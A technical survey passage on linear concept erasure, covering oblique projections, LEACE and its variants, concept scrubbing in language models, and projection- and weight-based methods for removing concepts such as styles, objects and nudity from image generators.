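When the angle between two concept directions is less than 90 degrees, deleting a concept that is present lowers the other concept's score. Suppose "airplane" and "sky" are 60 degrees apart and an image scores 2 on both. Deleting "airplane" lowers the "sky" score to 1, although the sky is still in the picture. For an image with an airplane and no sky (z = 2u), the "sky" score falls from 1 to 0, as it should. The formula subtracts 1 in both cases because the amount depends only on the "airplane" score, which is 2 for both images.

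Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, derive an edit that avoids this side effect. They look for small sets of concepts whose deletion changes an image classifier's prediction, so a change in the other concepts' scores would confuse the result. Their concept vectors come from text descriptions passed through CLIP, which means they need no labelled images. The edit is the smallest change to z that sets the score of concept i to zero and keeps all the other scores fixed:

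z' = z − (cᵢᵀz) C G⁻¹eᵢ.

The columns of C are the concept vectors, G = CᵀC holds their inner products, and eᵢ is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. For two unit vectors with cosine ρ, this becomes

z' = z − (uᵀz)(u − ρv)/(1 − ρ²).

The edit moves z along u − ρv, the part of u that is perpendicular to v, so the score on v does not change. This is an oblique projection, and it reduces to orthogonal projection when u and v are perpendicular.

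Two other papers, both on removing concepts from image generators, also use the part of u that is perpendicular to the concepts to be kept. The projection in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) deletes only the component of z along that part, multiplied by a factor that depends on how similar z is to the target concept. *OrthoEraser* (2026) subtracts a fixed multiple of it. For the image that scores 2 on both concepts, the possible edits compare as follows, with the similarity factor set to 1:

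| Edit | "Airplane" score | "Sky" score | Length of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Delete u | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Zero the score on u, keep the score on v | 0 | 2 | 2.31 |
| Delete only the part of u perpendicular to v | 1 | 2 | 1.15 |

The last edit changes the vector the least, but it leaves half of the "airplane" score, because a vector for sky alone also has a positive score on "airplane".

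Keeping the other scores fixed requires a larger edit when concepts are more similar. For two concepts whose directions have cosine ρ, the formula from Canizales and colleagues implies an edit of length |uᵀz|/√(1 − ρ²). This is 2.3 times as long as the edit made by ordinary projection at a cosine of 0.9, and 7.1 times as long at 0.99. An edit this large may produce a representation unlike anything the later layers received in training.

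With more concepts, the edit's length is |cᵢᵀz| divided by the distance from the unit vector cᵢ to the space spanned by the other concept vectors. The edit can therefore be large even if no two concepts are very similar. For 300 random directions in 512 dimensions, it would typically be about 1.5 times as long as the edit made by an ordinary projection. It would usually be longer still if the concepts were related.

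If cᵢ lies in the space spanned by the others, the edit is generally impossible. For example, if the vector for "red car" were proportional to the sum of those for "red" and "car", no edit could set the "red car" score to zero without changing the other two, unless those two already summed to zero. Canizales and colleagues replace G⁻¹ with a pseudoinverse, which exists even when G has no inverse. The edit then produces the achievable scores closest to the targets, so the deleted concept may keep a nonzero score and the others may change.

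A linear classifier may still detect a concept whose score is exactly zero. The score-preserving edit makes the class averages equal only if their difference is parallel to the direction of the edit, which is u − ρv for two concepts. Using a vector derived from text descriptions does not guarantee this.

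## Projecting after whitening: least-squares concept erasure

A linear classifier may still detect a concept after the concept's score is set to zero. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues prove that linear detection is impossible exactly when all classes have the same mean representation. They derive an edit, also called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), that meets this condition with the smallest possible change to the representations. The edit is an orthogonal projection in whitened coordinates, which connects erasure to concept whitening.

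### When linear detection is impossible

A representation linearly guards a concept if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, such as squared error or the log loss of logistic regression. (A loss is convex if its value at the average of several scores is never more than the average of its values at those scores.) By the theorem, linear guardedness is equivalent to equal class means, and also to zero covariance between every coordinate of the representation and the label.

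Jensen's inequality gives a short proof that equal means are enough. Let ℓ be the loss, μ_y the mean representation of class y, and μ the overall mean. For any weights w and offset b,

E[ℓ(wᵀz + b, y)] ≥ E[ℓ(wᵀμ_y + b, y)] = E[ℓ(wᵀμ + b, y)].

The first step replaces each input's score with the average score of its class, which can't raise the expected value of a convex loss. The second step holds because the class means are equal. Every input has the same score on the right-hand side, so that side is the loss of a constant guess, and no choice of w can achieve a lower loss.

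For the converse, consider the gradient of the log loss with respect to w at the best constant guess. With two classes, it is −p(1 − p)Δμ, where p is the share of inputs with the concept. If the class means differ, a small step in w along Δμ therefore lowers the loss. The covariance between the representation and a label of 0 or 1 is p(1 − p)Δμ, so the covariance condition is equivalent to equal class means.

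Accuracy and AUC are not convex losses, so the theorem does not cover them directly. In the earlier example with an outlier at −9, the class means are equal, yet the coordinate has an AUC of 0.9. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AUC in general. It adds that a probe trained to the optimum with the log loss gives the same output for every example in guarded data, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. The theorem therefore rules out finding a useful linear probe by ordinary training, but some other linear score may still rank the examples well.

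### The condition on an eraser

Suppose that an eraser is affine, meaning that it multiplies z by a matrix P and adds a constant vector. It multiplies the mean difference by P too, so the edited representations guard the concept exactly when

PΔμ = 0.

With more than two classes, P must map every difference between class means to zero. *MidSteer* (2026) extends the approach to steering generative models and describes erasure as a problem of controlling covariance.

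Many matrices satisfy this condition, because it fixes which direction P must delete but not where P sends the representations. Mean Projection, for example, moves every representation parallel to Δμ until it reaches the subspace perpendicular to Δμ. Any weighted average of two matrices that satisfy the condition also satisfies it.

### Whiten, project, undo the whitening

LEACE uses this freedom to make the edit small. It whitens the representations, deletes the direction of the whitened mean difference WΔμ with an orthogonal projection, and then undoes the whitening. As a formula,

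r(z) = z − W⁻¹ΠW(z − μ),

where Π is the orthogonal projection onto WΔμ, or onto the span of all the whitened mean differences when there are more than two classes. If some directions have no variance, W has no inverse and a pseudoinverse takes its place. The mean μ stays where it is.

For two classes, multiplying out the matrices gives

r(z) = z − [ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) / (ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ)] Δμ.

The expression in square brackets is a single number, a weighted sum whose weights, Σ⁻¹Δμ, point in the direction of Fisher's discriminant. LEACE therefore combines the two ways of finding a concept direction by moving each representation along the mean difference, by an amount that the probe weights determine. This is an oblique projection of the form I − abᵀ introduced earlier, with a = Δμ and b proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ. It is orthogonal only if Δμ is an eigenvector of Σ.

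In the running example, the symmetric whitening matrix sends the input (2, 1) to (1, 0). The whitened mean difference points along (2, −1), and deleting that direction leaves (0.2, 0.4). Undoing the whitening gives (0.8, 1). For a general input,

r(z) = (0.8z₂, z₂).

LEACE leaves the second coordinate unchanged because its average is the same for both labels. It replaces the first with 0.8z₂, the best linear estimate of z₁ from z₂ (0.8 is the covariance of 4 divided by the variance of 5). Mean Projection maps the same input to (0, z₂), which discards the part of z₁ that can be linearly predicted from z₂. The average squared change is 5 for Mean Projection and 1.8 for LEACE. Both methods remove the linear relationship between the label and the representation.

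Any whitening matrix W gives the same result. The formula for two classes depends on W only through WᵀW, which equals Σ⁻¹ for every whitening matrix, so a rotation after whitening cancels out when the whitening is undone. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026), for example, builds LEACE from a triangular factor of the covariance matrix instead of the symmetric square root.

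That paper also applies LEACE to a concept that is a vector of numbers. LEACE extends to numerical concepts if the loss is squared error. In one of the paper's examples, however, the covariance matrix between representation and concept is invertible, so the only linear map that removes all covariance sends every representation to zero. This happens even though the individual covariances are small, because LEACE removes every correlation regardless of its size.

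### Why no affine eraser makes a smaller edit

Erasing a concept can take a smaller edit than an orthogonal projection makes. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point of a given subspace, but erasure leaves the choice of subspace open. In the running example, Mean Projection moves the representations onto the vertical axis, while LEACE moves them onto the line through (0.8, 1), which is closer to most of the data.

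LEACE must replace each coordinate zᵢ with a linear combination of coordinates that is uncorrelated with the label. The replacement with the smallest average squared error is the least-squares fit to zᵢ using only such combinations. This fit is an orthogonal projection in a space whose vectors are random variables and whose inner product is covariance. Whitening turns that inner product into the ordinary dot product, so LEACE gets the optimal replacement by whitening, projecting orthogonally, and then reversing the whitening.

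The same argument applies to any weighted sum of coordinates vᵀz, which is why one edit is the smallest under many measures of size. An inner-product norm measures the squared length of a change e as eᵀMe, where M is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. This is a weighted sum of the squared changes along M's eigenvectors. LEACE makes each of those changes as small as possible separately, so its edit is the smallest under every norm of this kind, including ordinary distance and distance after whitening.

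How much LEACE saves depends on the shape of the data. For two classes, a calculation that is not in the paper gives the ratio of the two average squared changes, Mean Projection's to LEACE's, as

(uᵀΣu)(uᵀΣ⁻¹u),

where u is the mean difference scaled to length one. The ratio is 1 when u is an eigenvector of Σ. If the largest and smallest variances are 9 and 1, it can reach 2.8, which is its value in the running example. If they differ by a factor of 100, it can reach 25.

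The smaller edit helps only if the readout is frozen. Both maps delete the same direction, so they make the same pairs of inputs identical, and (0.8z₂, z₂) can be computed from (0, z₂). A linear readout refitted without a penalty on its weights therefore makes the same predictions from either output, as He and colleagues note for another pair of erasers that delete the same direction. A frozen readout still applies the weight it learned for the original first coordinate, and LEACE puts a plausible value there.

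Oblique projections can lengthen individual vectors, whereas orthogonal projections never do. For example, LEACE sends (0, 1) to (0.8, 1), which has length 1.28. When Belrose and colleagues first applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, the representations at some layers of some models grew without limit. To prevent this, they compute the total variance after the edit. If it exceeds the original variance, they average the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal one until the two variances match. The averaged matrix still sends Δμ to zero, so the guarantee still holds.

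This check would never fail with an exact covariance matrix, because each edited coordinate is a least-squares fit and can't have more variance than the original. A failure therefore suggests numerical error, probably in directions with very little variance, where small errors in Σ cause large errors in its inverse.

### Zeroing a concept axis

The middle step of LEACE can be the same operation as switching off one axis of a concept-whitening layer. The comparison below is a new derivation and does not come from the papers on either method. The layer's output is QᵀW(z − μ). Setting the activation on the axis q to zero, then undoing the rotation and the whitening, gives

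z − W⁻¹qqᵀW(z − μ).

This is the LEACE formula with qqᵀ in place of Π. The two are equal exactly when q points along the whitened mean difference. The best axis points that way if the layer has a single concept and the concept images are a fair sample of the main images that show it. In the running example, this axis is (2, −1)/√5, and zeroing it and then undoing the whitening gives (0.8z₂, z₂). If the readout takes whitened inputs, undoing the whitening is unnecessary.

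If the axis is θ degrees away from the whitened mean difference, the part of that difference perpendicular to the axis remains. Its length is sin θ times the original length. Because the coordinates are white, the share of the label's variance that a linear fit can explain falls to

sin²θ × (the share before the edit).

If the alignment step in the running example starts from the axis (1, 0), the axis is 26.6 degrees off. Zeroing it reduces the explained share of the label's variance from 55.6% to 11.1%. After the single Cayley update described earlier, the axis is 7.7 degrees off and zeroing it leaves only 1.0%, so small errors in the axis matter little by this measure.

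Correlated concepts cause larger errors because the axes must stay perpendicular even when the whitened means are not. The table gives the surviving share for the cases worked out earlier, assuming the concept images come from the main dataset.

| Two concepts in whitened space | Axis error | Explained variance that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 60° apart, equal lengths | 15° | 6.7% |
| 30° apart, equal lengths | 30° | 25% |
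| 60° apart, the longer of two unequal means | 9.9° | 3.0% |
| 60° apart, the shorter of two unequal means | 20.1° | 11.8% |

The remaining 6.7% can be enough to detect the concept. Suppose that two equally common classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, and that a linear fit explains 80% of the label's variance. The best linear score then has an AUC of 0.998. After the layer zeroes an axis 15 degrees from the concept direction, a new linear classifier can still reach an AUC of 0.63.

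In the exact solution to the alignment problem, the two concept axes span the same plane as the two concept means, so zeroing both axes would remove both concepts completely. To remove "airplane" but keep "sky", it is better to ignore the concept axes and project out the whitened mean difference for "airplane". Mean Projection and LEACE are the same map on the layer's output because its covariance is the identity matrix.

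Concept images from another dataset are a separate source of error. With Chen and colleagues' cropped objects, for example, the average whitened image of an airplane combines the effect of airplanes with the effect of cropping. If the cropping effect is perpendicular to the airplane effect and half as long, the axis is 26.6 degrees off and 20% of the explained variance remains after projection. If the two effects are equally long, half remains. Correcting this requires airplane labels for the main images, and concept whitening is attractive partly because it doesn't need them.

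### Gender in BERT representations

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies labelled with gender and profession, the task Ravfogel and colleagues had used for R-LACE. They took the final-layer representation of the token BERT places at the start of a text, and trained logistic regression to predict gender from it after each edit. They varied the number of directions INLP and R-LACE deleted from 1 to 100, while LEACE deleted one.

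LEACE was the only method that reduced accuracy to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close, as the theorem predicts, because its best single direction must also be close to the mean difference. INLP did not come close. LEACE was also about 100 times faster, because it uses only means and covariances.

They then measured the effect on predicting professions. For each profession, they compared the share of women whom the classifier correctly assigned to it with the share of men, then took the root mean square of the gaps. Their account suggests that the figures in the middle row come from a readout trained before the edit.

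| Readout | Profession accuracy | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Original representations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE, readout apparently frozen | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, readout refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Before the edit, the correlation between the gap for a profession and the proportion of women in it was 0.867. After the edit, with the same readout as in the middle row, it was 0.392.

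Refitting the readout brought back about two thirds of the gap that erasure had removed, even though no linear classifier could predict gender better than a constant guess. This is possible because equal class means guarantee only that each linear score has the same average for women and men overall. The averages can still differ between women and men within a profession, and the gap in correct assignments depends on those differences. Linear guardedness therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment within professions.

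### Using the true label, or a nonlinear guess

LEACE has to estimate the concept from the representation, but an edit that can use the true label can be smaller still. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, describes such a version in a blog post and calls it Oracle LEACE. With a label y of 1 or 0, it computes

z' = z − (y − p)Δμ.

If the classes are equally common, this subtracts half the mean difference from every input with the concept and adds the same amount to every input without it, which makes the class means equal.

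EleutherAI also derived a version called Free Form LEACE, which needs no true labels and is not restricted to affine maps. They prove that it makes the smallest edit of any function of the representation alone. It requires the probability that the concept is present given z, which is hard to estimate in many dimensions. A neural network trained on a large dataset might approximate it.

For two classes, a little algebra puts all three versions in one form. Let g be a guess at the label, and R² the share of the label's variance that the guess explains. Then

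z' = z − (g − p)Δμ / R²,

and the average squared change is p(1 − p)‖Δμ‖²/R². LEACE uses the best linear guess, Free Form LEACE the best guess of any kind, and Oracle LEACE the label itself, for which R² is 1. The better the guess, the smaller the edit. In the running example the changes are as follows.

| Edit | Average squared change | What it needs for a new input |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Projection | 5.0 | The representation |
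| LEACE | 1.8 | The representation |
| Free Form LEACE (if both classes are normal with equal covariance) | 1.6 | The representation and an estimated probability |
| Oracle LEACE | 1.0 | The representation and the true label |

Oracle LEACE makes a smaller edit, but EleutherAI warns that because the edit depends on the true label, it can add information about the concept that a nonlinear classifier can use. For example, suppose a coordinate is always 0 or 1, and is 1 for 60% of inputs with the concept and 40% of those without. If the two classes are equally common, the best guess of the label from this coordinate is right 60% of the time. Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.1 from inputs with the concept and adds 0.1 to the others. Inputs with the concept now have a value of −0.1 or 0.9, and the others have 0.1 or 1.1, so a nonlinear classifier can identify every label.

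In the group's preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on data edited this way often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore advises against training deep networks on such representations. It suspects that Oracle LEACE is most useful for a frozen model, which can't adapt to the traces the edit leaves. Ordinary LEACE doesn't have this problem because its output is a fixed function of the representation, so it can't add information about the label.

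### What happens on new data

The guarantee applies to the data used to compute the means and covariances. After LEACE, a fully trained logistic probe has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on those data, whatever the concept. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, call this result an algebraic sanity check. It confirms that the code is correct but doesn't show whether the erasure holds on new inputs.

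Errors in estimating Σ do not weaken the guarantee on the fitting data. With a poor estimate of Σ, the formula for two classes still sends the estimated Δμ to zero, but the edit is larger than necessary. Unstable whitening, a problem for concept-whitening layers, is therefore less of a threat here. On new data, however, the true mean difference is not quite parallel to the estimated one, and the edit does not remove the part that lies outside the estimated direction.

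He and colleagues estimate the size of this remainder. When the concept is strong compared with the sampling error, the squared length of the remaining mean difference, in whitened coordinates, is about

(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p)),

for d coordinates and n fitting examples. The strength of the concept does not appear in it. An obvious concept and a moderately strong one leave equally large traces, and halving the length of the trace takes four times as much data.

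For normally distributed classes, this gives a rough upper limit on a linear classifier's AUC. With 768 coordinates and two equally common classes, the limit is 0.65 for 10,000 fitting examples and 0.55 for 100,000. A real classifier would usually do worse, because it has to estimate the remaining direction from its own limited data.

He and colleagues also measured the effect on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling". They applied LEACE to the 768-coordinate representations of four image networks, for 85 pairs of attributes, and split the photographs so that no person appeared in both the fitting and the test data. A linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data for every pair and network. On new people, the average AUC of linear classifiers was between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the network. Based on their description of the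 splits, each eraser was fitted on roughly 93,000 images. For that number, the formula gives a limit of 0.55 for an attribute that half the people have and 0.62 for one that 5% have, so sampling error alone could explain these results.

Erasure is much less complete when the direction is estimated from a small sample. Jin and colleagues generated data with 1,024 independent coordinates, in which the sign of the first coordinate determined the label. Deleting that coordinate would remove the concept completely, but they instead deleted the mean difference estimated from a sample. They then trained a new classifier on separate data and tested it on a third set. Its AUC was 0.881 when the mean difference was estimated from 100 examples and 0.572 when it was estimated from 8,000. The true mean difference has a length of 1.6, while the error in an estimate from 100 examples has a length of about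 6.4, so the deletion mostly removes a random direction.

They found the same pattern when they used LEACE to erase hand-object contact from a video model's representations. To stabilise the covariance estimate, they shrank it towards a multiple of the identity matrix. On one dataset, the AUC after erasure fell from 0.876 with 100 fitting examples to 0.647 with 6,000. On another, it fell from 0.927 with 100 to 0.626 with 4,000. In earlier tests on the two datasets, probes of the unedited representations had scored 0.885 and 0.944, so erasers fitted to 100 examples removed almost nothing. If a classifier still works after erasure, the reason may therefore be a small fitting sample rather than a concept that occupies many directions.

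## Projecting directions out inside language and image models

In the tests so far, the edited representation mostly went straight to a linear classifier. Inside a deep network, many layers may follow the edit. These layers are nonlinear, so they can rebuild a concept from what the edit leaves behind. They were also trained on unedited representations, so unfamiliar inputs may disrupt their output for reasons unrelated to the concept.

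A made-up example shows how a layer can rebuild a concept. Half of the inputs have the concept. The first coordinate averages +1 for inputs with the concept and −1 for the others. The second is +2 or −2 at random for inputs with the concept and 0 for the others, so it averages 0 in both classes. LEACE makes the class means equal by setting the first coordinate to zero, and it leaves the second unchanged. Suppose the next layer replaces negative values of the second coordinate with zero, as many networks do. That coordinate now averages 1 for inputs with the concept and 0 for the others, so a linear classifier can detect the concept again.

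Language models can also recover a removed concept from other tokens, because their attention layers pass information between positions. If an edit removes part-of-speech information from the representation of "dog", a later layer may still use the preceding "the" to identify the word as a noun.

### Concept scrubbing

Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit the erasers in order, from the first layer to the last. At each layer they compute the means and covariances, fit an eraser, edit the representations with it, and pass the edited versions to the next layer.

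Erasers that are all fitted to the unedited network may not work when switched on together, because each edit changes the input to later layers. Suppose the next layer in the example passes the first coordinate on unchanged. The mean difference after that layer is (2, 1) in the unedited network, but (0, 1) once LEACE has edited the previous layer. An eraser fitted to the unedited network sends only multiples of (2, 1) to zero, so it doesn't remove (0, 1) and the concept remains.

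In Belrose and colleagues' experiments, storing the representations of all the fitting text between layers took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing them for each layer avoids this storage, but makes the total computation grow with the square of the number of layers. Belrose and colleagues say that INLP cannot be used to edit several layers, because it deletes so many directions that the language model's output turns into gibberish.

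### Removing part of speech from language models

They used scrubbing to measure how much language models rely on part of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. They tested three LLaMA models from Meta and four Pythia models from EleutherAI, with 160 million to 30 billion parameters. For each family, they fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens of text similar to its training data and tested them on another 4.2 million. The program spaCy supplied the part-of-speech labels.

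The experiment compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which deletes the same directions by orthogonal projection. SAL does not adjust for correlations between coordinates. It also projects the raw representations instead of the centred ones, so it can shift their mean. The control deleted the same number of random directions at every layer, chosen anew for each batch.

The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text. One extra bit means the model assigns each byte half the probability on average. The last row is the loss from predicting each token by its overall frequency, without using the context.

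| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

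Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. LEACE raised the loss by 1.0 to 2.9 bits, while random deletion raised it by at most 0.09 bits. SAL raised the loss more than LEACE did in every model, which they attribute to SAL damaging other useful features. They would have overestimated the importance of part of speech if they had used only SAL.

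LEACE probably also overestimates how much the models rely on part of speech. After erasure, three of the four Pythia models predicted worse than token frequencies alone. Losing part-of-speech information should not make a model worse than one that ignores context, so some of the added loss must come from later layers failing on unfamiliar inputs. The LLaMA results are more convincing because their losses stayed well below 2.90, the loss from token frequencies alone.

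The random control also probably removes much less variance than LEACE. Deleting 17 random directions from LLaMA 7B's 4,096-dimensional space removes only 0.4% of the variance on average, and the directions for part of speech may hold far more. The control therefore shows that losing a few dimensions is harmless, but not that losing as much variance as LEACE removes would be. Random directions matched for variance would be a stronger control.

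Part of speech is also a very broad concept that affects almost every word. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts and for checks of whether scrubbing changes a model's behaviour as expected.

Later researchers have used scrubbing on other models. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) uses it to remove information about the speaker's gender from speech recognition models. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) removes syntactic features from models trained for translation and semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning.

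The 2025 paper checks whether scrubbing has side effects. Translating single content words from English to Japanese requires no syntax, so scrubbing should not impair it. A linear classifier trained on the encoder's final layer did only slightly worse at this task after scrubbing. Information about word meaning was therefore still present, but because the classifier was newly trained, the test does not show that the model's own later layers could still use it.

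The paper also uses linear probes to check that the syntactic features are gone, and argues that any nonlinear traces should have a negligible effect. But linear probes can't detect nonlinear traces, and LEACE guarantees that the probes fail on the data used to fit it. The effect on the models' main tasks is better evidence, and the paper takes it to mean that most of the syntactic information the models use is linear.

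### Projection during training

A frozen network cannot adapt when a concept is projected out, but a network trained with the projection in place can learn to work without the concept. Belrose and colleagues therefore suggest adding concept scrubbing to pretraining or fine-tuning.

A short calculation, not from their paper, shows what a fixed projection does during fine-tuning. Let a layer with weights W receive Pz instead of z, where P = I − uuᵀ deletes the unit vector u. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for the weights is

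g(Pz)ᵀ.

Multiplying this gradient by u gives zero because Pz is perpendicular to u. Gradient descent therefore never changes Wu, the layer's response to the deleted direction. If the developer removes the projection after fine-tuning, the layer responds to u exactly as it did before fine-tuning. This is only approximately true with weight decay, or with optimisers such as Adam that scale each weight's step separately.

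The projection can also slow or prevent learning of the intended task, since the layer can't learn to use anything else that lies along u. It also doesn't stop earlier layers from moving the unwanted information to another direction. Refitting the eraser during training would remove the information wherever a linear classifier could find it. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether the network would then learn to encode the concept entirely nonlinearly.

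### Deleting a concept from an image generator's text input

Developers of image generators use projection to stop a model from generating an object, artistic style or kind of content. Most of these models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. A text encoder turns the prompt into one representation per token, and cross-attention layers feed these into the image. Each cross-attention layer computes a key and a value from every token's representation. The keys mostly determine where in the image a token has an effect, and the values determine what appears there.

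Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, therefore edit only the values. They compute a value vector t for the target concept and replace the prompt's value vector v at each position with

v − (tᵀv / tᵀt) t.

This is the orthogonal projection from earlier, written for a vector t of any length. The method needs no training and applies the projection in every cross-attention layer at every denoising step. For a name of several tokens, such as "Van Gogh", t comes from the last token, whose representation also contains information about the earlier ones. For several targets, the method removes the components along an orthonormal basis for their span, as described earlier.

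Plain projection sometimes removed too much from prompts about other things. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust how much they delete at each token, using the cosine between the token's value vector and the target's, so tokens that have little to do with the target lose less. This protects unrelated concepts better than similar ones, which also have a high cosine with the target.

### Leaving out what the target shares with other concepts

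Several methods from 2026 protect similar concepts by deleting only the part of the target direction that is perpendicular to the concepts to be kept, as in the earlier example of "airplane" and "sky". If d is the target direction and P is now the orthogonal projection onto the space that the kept concepts span, this part is

d* = (I − P)d.

The shared part, Pd, stays in the representation. If d has length one and makes an angle φ with the kept space, deleting d* from d leaves a vector whose score on the target is cos²φ. If the "airplane" and "sky" directions are 60 degrees apart, an image with only an airplane keeps 25% of its "airplane" score. Protecting more concepts leaves more of the target. With 300 random kept directions in 768 dimensions, an average of 300/768, or 39%, of the score remains. If the kept concepts span the whole space, d* is zero and the edit does nothing.

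*OrthoEraser* applies this formula to features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It finds the features that respond most strongly to sexual or violent prompts compared with harmless ones. It then subtracts these features, runs the autoencoder again, and protects the harmless features whose activations changed most.

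The method subtracts 3d* instead of d* because unwanted content still appeared with smaller factors. The larger factor can make up for the shared part that remains. For a representation equal to d, a factor of 1/sin²φ would bring the target score to zero, as in the score-preserving edit described earlier. A factor of 3 does this when φ is about 35 degrees and overshoots at larger angles.

On a set of prompts that often produce inappropriate images, a nudity detector found 646 exposed body parts in images from the unedited model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 5 after the edit. The edit hardly changed how well images matched ordinary captions, as measured by CLIP (31.34 before and 31.33 after). For violence, the edit lowered the share of flagged images from 40.1% to 15.6%, while an earlier method in the same comparison lowered it to 14.2%.

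*OrthoEraser* also reports that subtracting the sensitive features directly left 17 detections and lowered the CLIP score to 30.87. It lists the same figures for an earlier method, so direct subtraction may differ from the paper's own edit in more than the projection. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that protecting the shared part caused the improvement.

### Choosing which concepts to protect

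Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) test the formula more clearly in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*. They edit value vectors as Wang and colleagues do, but first remove from the target directions any component in the span of the kept concepts. They also choose the concepts differently, by measuring how each token in the text encoder's vocabulary changes the noise that the model predicts. Among the tokens with effects similar to the target's, they delete those whose images usually show the target. They keep all other tokens.

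Finally, they search for new text vectors that make the edited model produce the target again. They take the part of each vector that is perpendicular to the kept concepts and, if it is large enough, add it to the deleted directions.

The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier still found the target when the prompt asked for it. The last column gives the CLIP score for ordinary captions after the edit for garbage trucks.

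| Edit | Van Gogh's style (%) | Garbage truck (%) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 96.2 | 31.36 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 5.0 | 0.0 | 30.83 |
| Protected projection, fixed concept lists | 72.0 | 92.0 | 30.85 |
| Searched lists, no protection | 6.0 | 9.0 | 31.12 |
| Searched lists, with protection | 3.0 | 4.0 | 31.25 |
| Searched lists, protection and added directions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.29 |

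With fixed lists, protected projection barely removed the style or the truck, as the formula predicts when the target shares most of its direction with the kept concepts. It still lowered the CLIP score about as much as Wang and colleagues' full deletion did. With the searched lists, protection slightly improved both erasure and the CLIP score, so the choice of concepts mattered more than the projection. Nudity was an exception, as even the fixed lists reduced it from 65.2% to 2.1%.

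Saha and colleagues report that the kept set contains about 40,000 tokens on average. Text representations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have only 768 coordinates, so 40,000 tokens would normally span the whole space and leave nothing to delete. In practice, then, the projection must use a smaller set of kept directions.

### Changing the weights

The same direction d* appears in a method that edits the model's weights once, so that nothing has to be computed during generation. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, start with the target's text representation c and project it onto the span of some safe concepts, which gives a replacement c*. They then look for the smallest change to a weight matrix W₀ that makes the layer treat c like c* and leaves its output for every kept concept unchanged. With d* = (I − P)c, their solution for one target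 can be written as

W = W₀ − W₀(c − c*)d*ᵀ / ‖d*‖².

If the safe concepts span the same space as the kept ones, then c − c* equals d*, and the new weights are W₀ times the orthogonal projection that removes d*. The layer's output for the target is then the same as its original output for the shared part alone. If the safe concepts span a different space, the replacement can leave out some of the shared part, but the change to the weights becomes large when d* is short.

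Zhang and colleagues erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. An image classifier recognised the target in 85.9% of images before the edit and 0.8% after it, while accuracy on the other nine objects fell by 2.4 points on average. With unified concept editing, an earlier method that uses least squares to balance erasing the target against preserving other concepts, the classifier still recognised the target in 7.8% of images, and accuracy on the other objects fell by 6.7 points. Artistic styles were harder to remove. Recognition of the target style fell from 79.5% to 11.7%, but accuracy on the other styles fell by only 0.5 points.

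According to the formula, the kept objects should not have changed at all. Zhang and colleagues explain that the formula protects each concept's text representation on its own, whereas the model adds information about each token's position and mixes tokens through attention. In FLUX, a newer image generator, they avoided the position problem by editing the embedding layers instead. The kept objects then lost 0.6 points on average, and the targets were still recognised in 1.3% of images, almost all of which showed churches.

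### Rotating instead of deleting

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, multiply a layer's weights W by an orthogonal matrix Q, which removes nothing from the representation. They choose Q so that the output for a target concept moves close to the original output for a substitute, while the outputs for kept concepts stay almost the same. For a single target, this is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which also arises for the axes in concept whitening.

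Multiplying by Qᵀ reverses the rotation, so a newly trained linear probe could detect the target in the layer's output as well as before. The method therefore does not achieve concept erasure in the sense of linear guardedness. It removes the concept from the images because the later layers are frozen and process the rotated output as something else.

Sun and colleagues argue that rotation suits image generators because the direction of a layer's weight vectors matters more than their length. In a small demonstration with one concept, the model still drew a cat when they halved the weights, but a small rotation of the whole layer changed the animal. Rotating each weight vector separately damaged the whole image.

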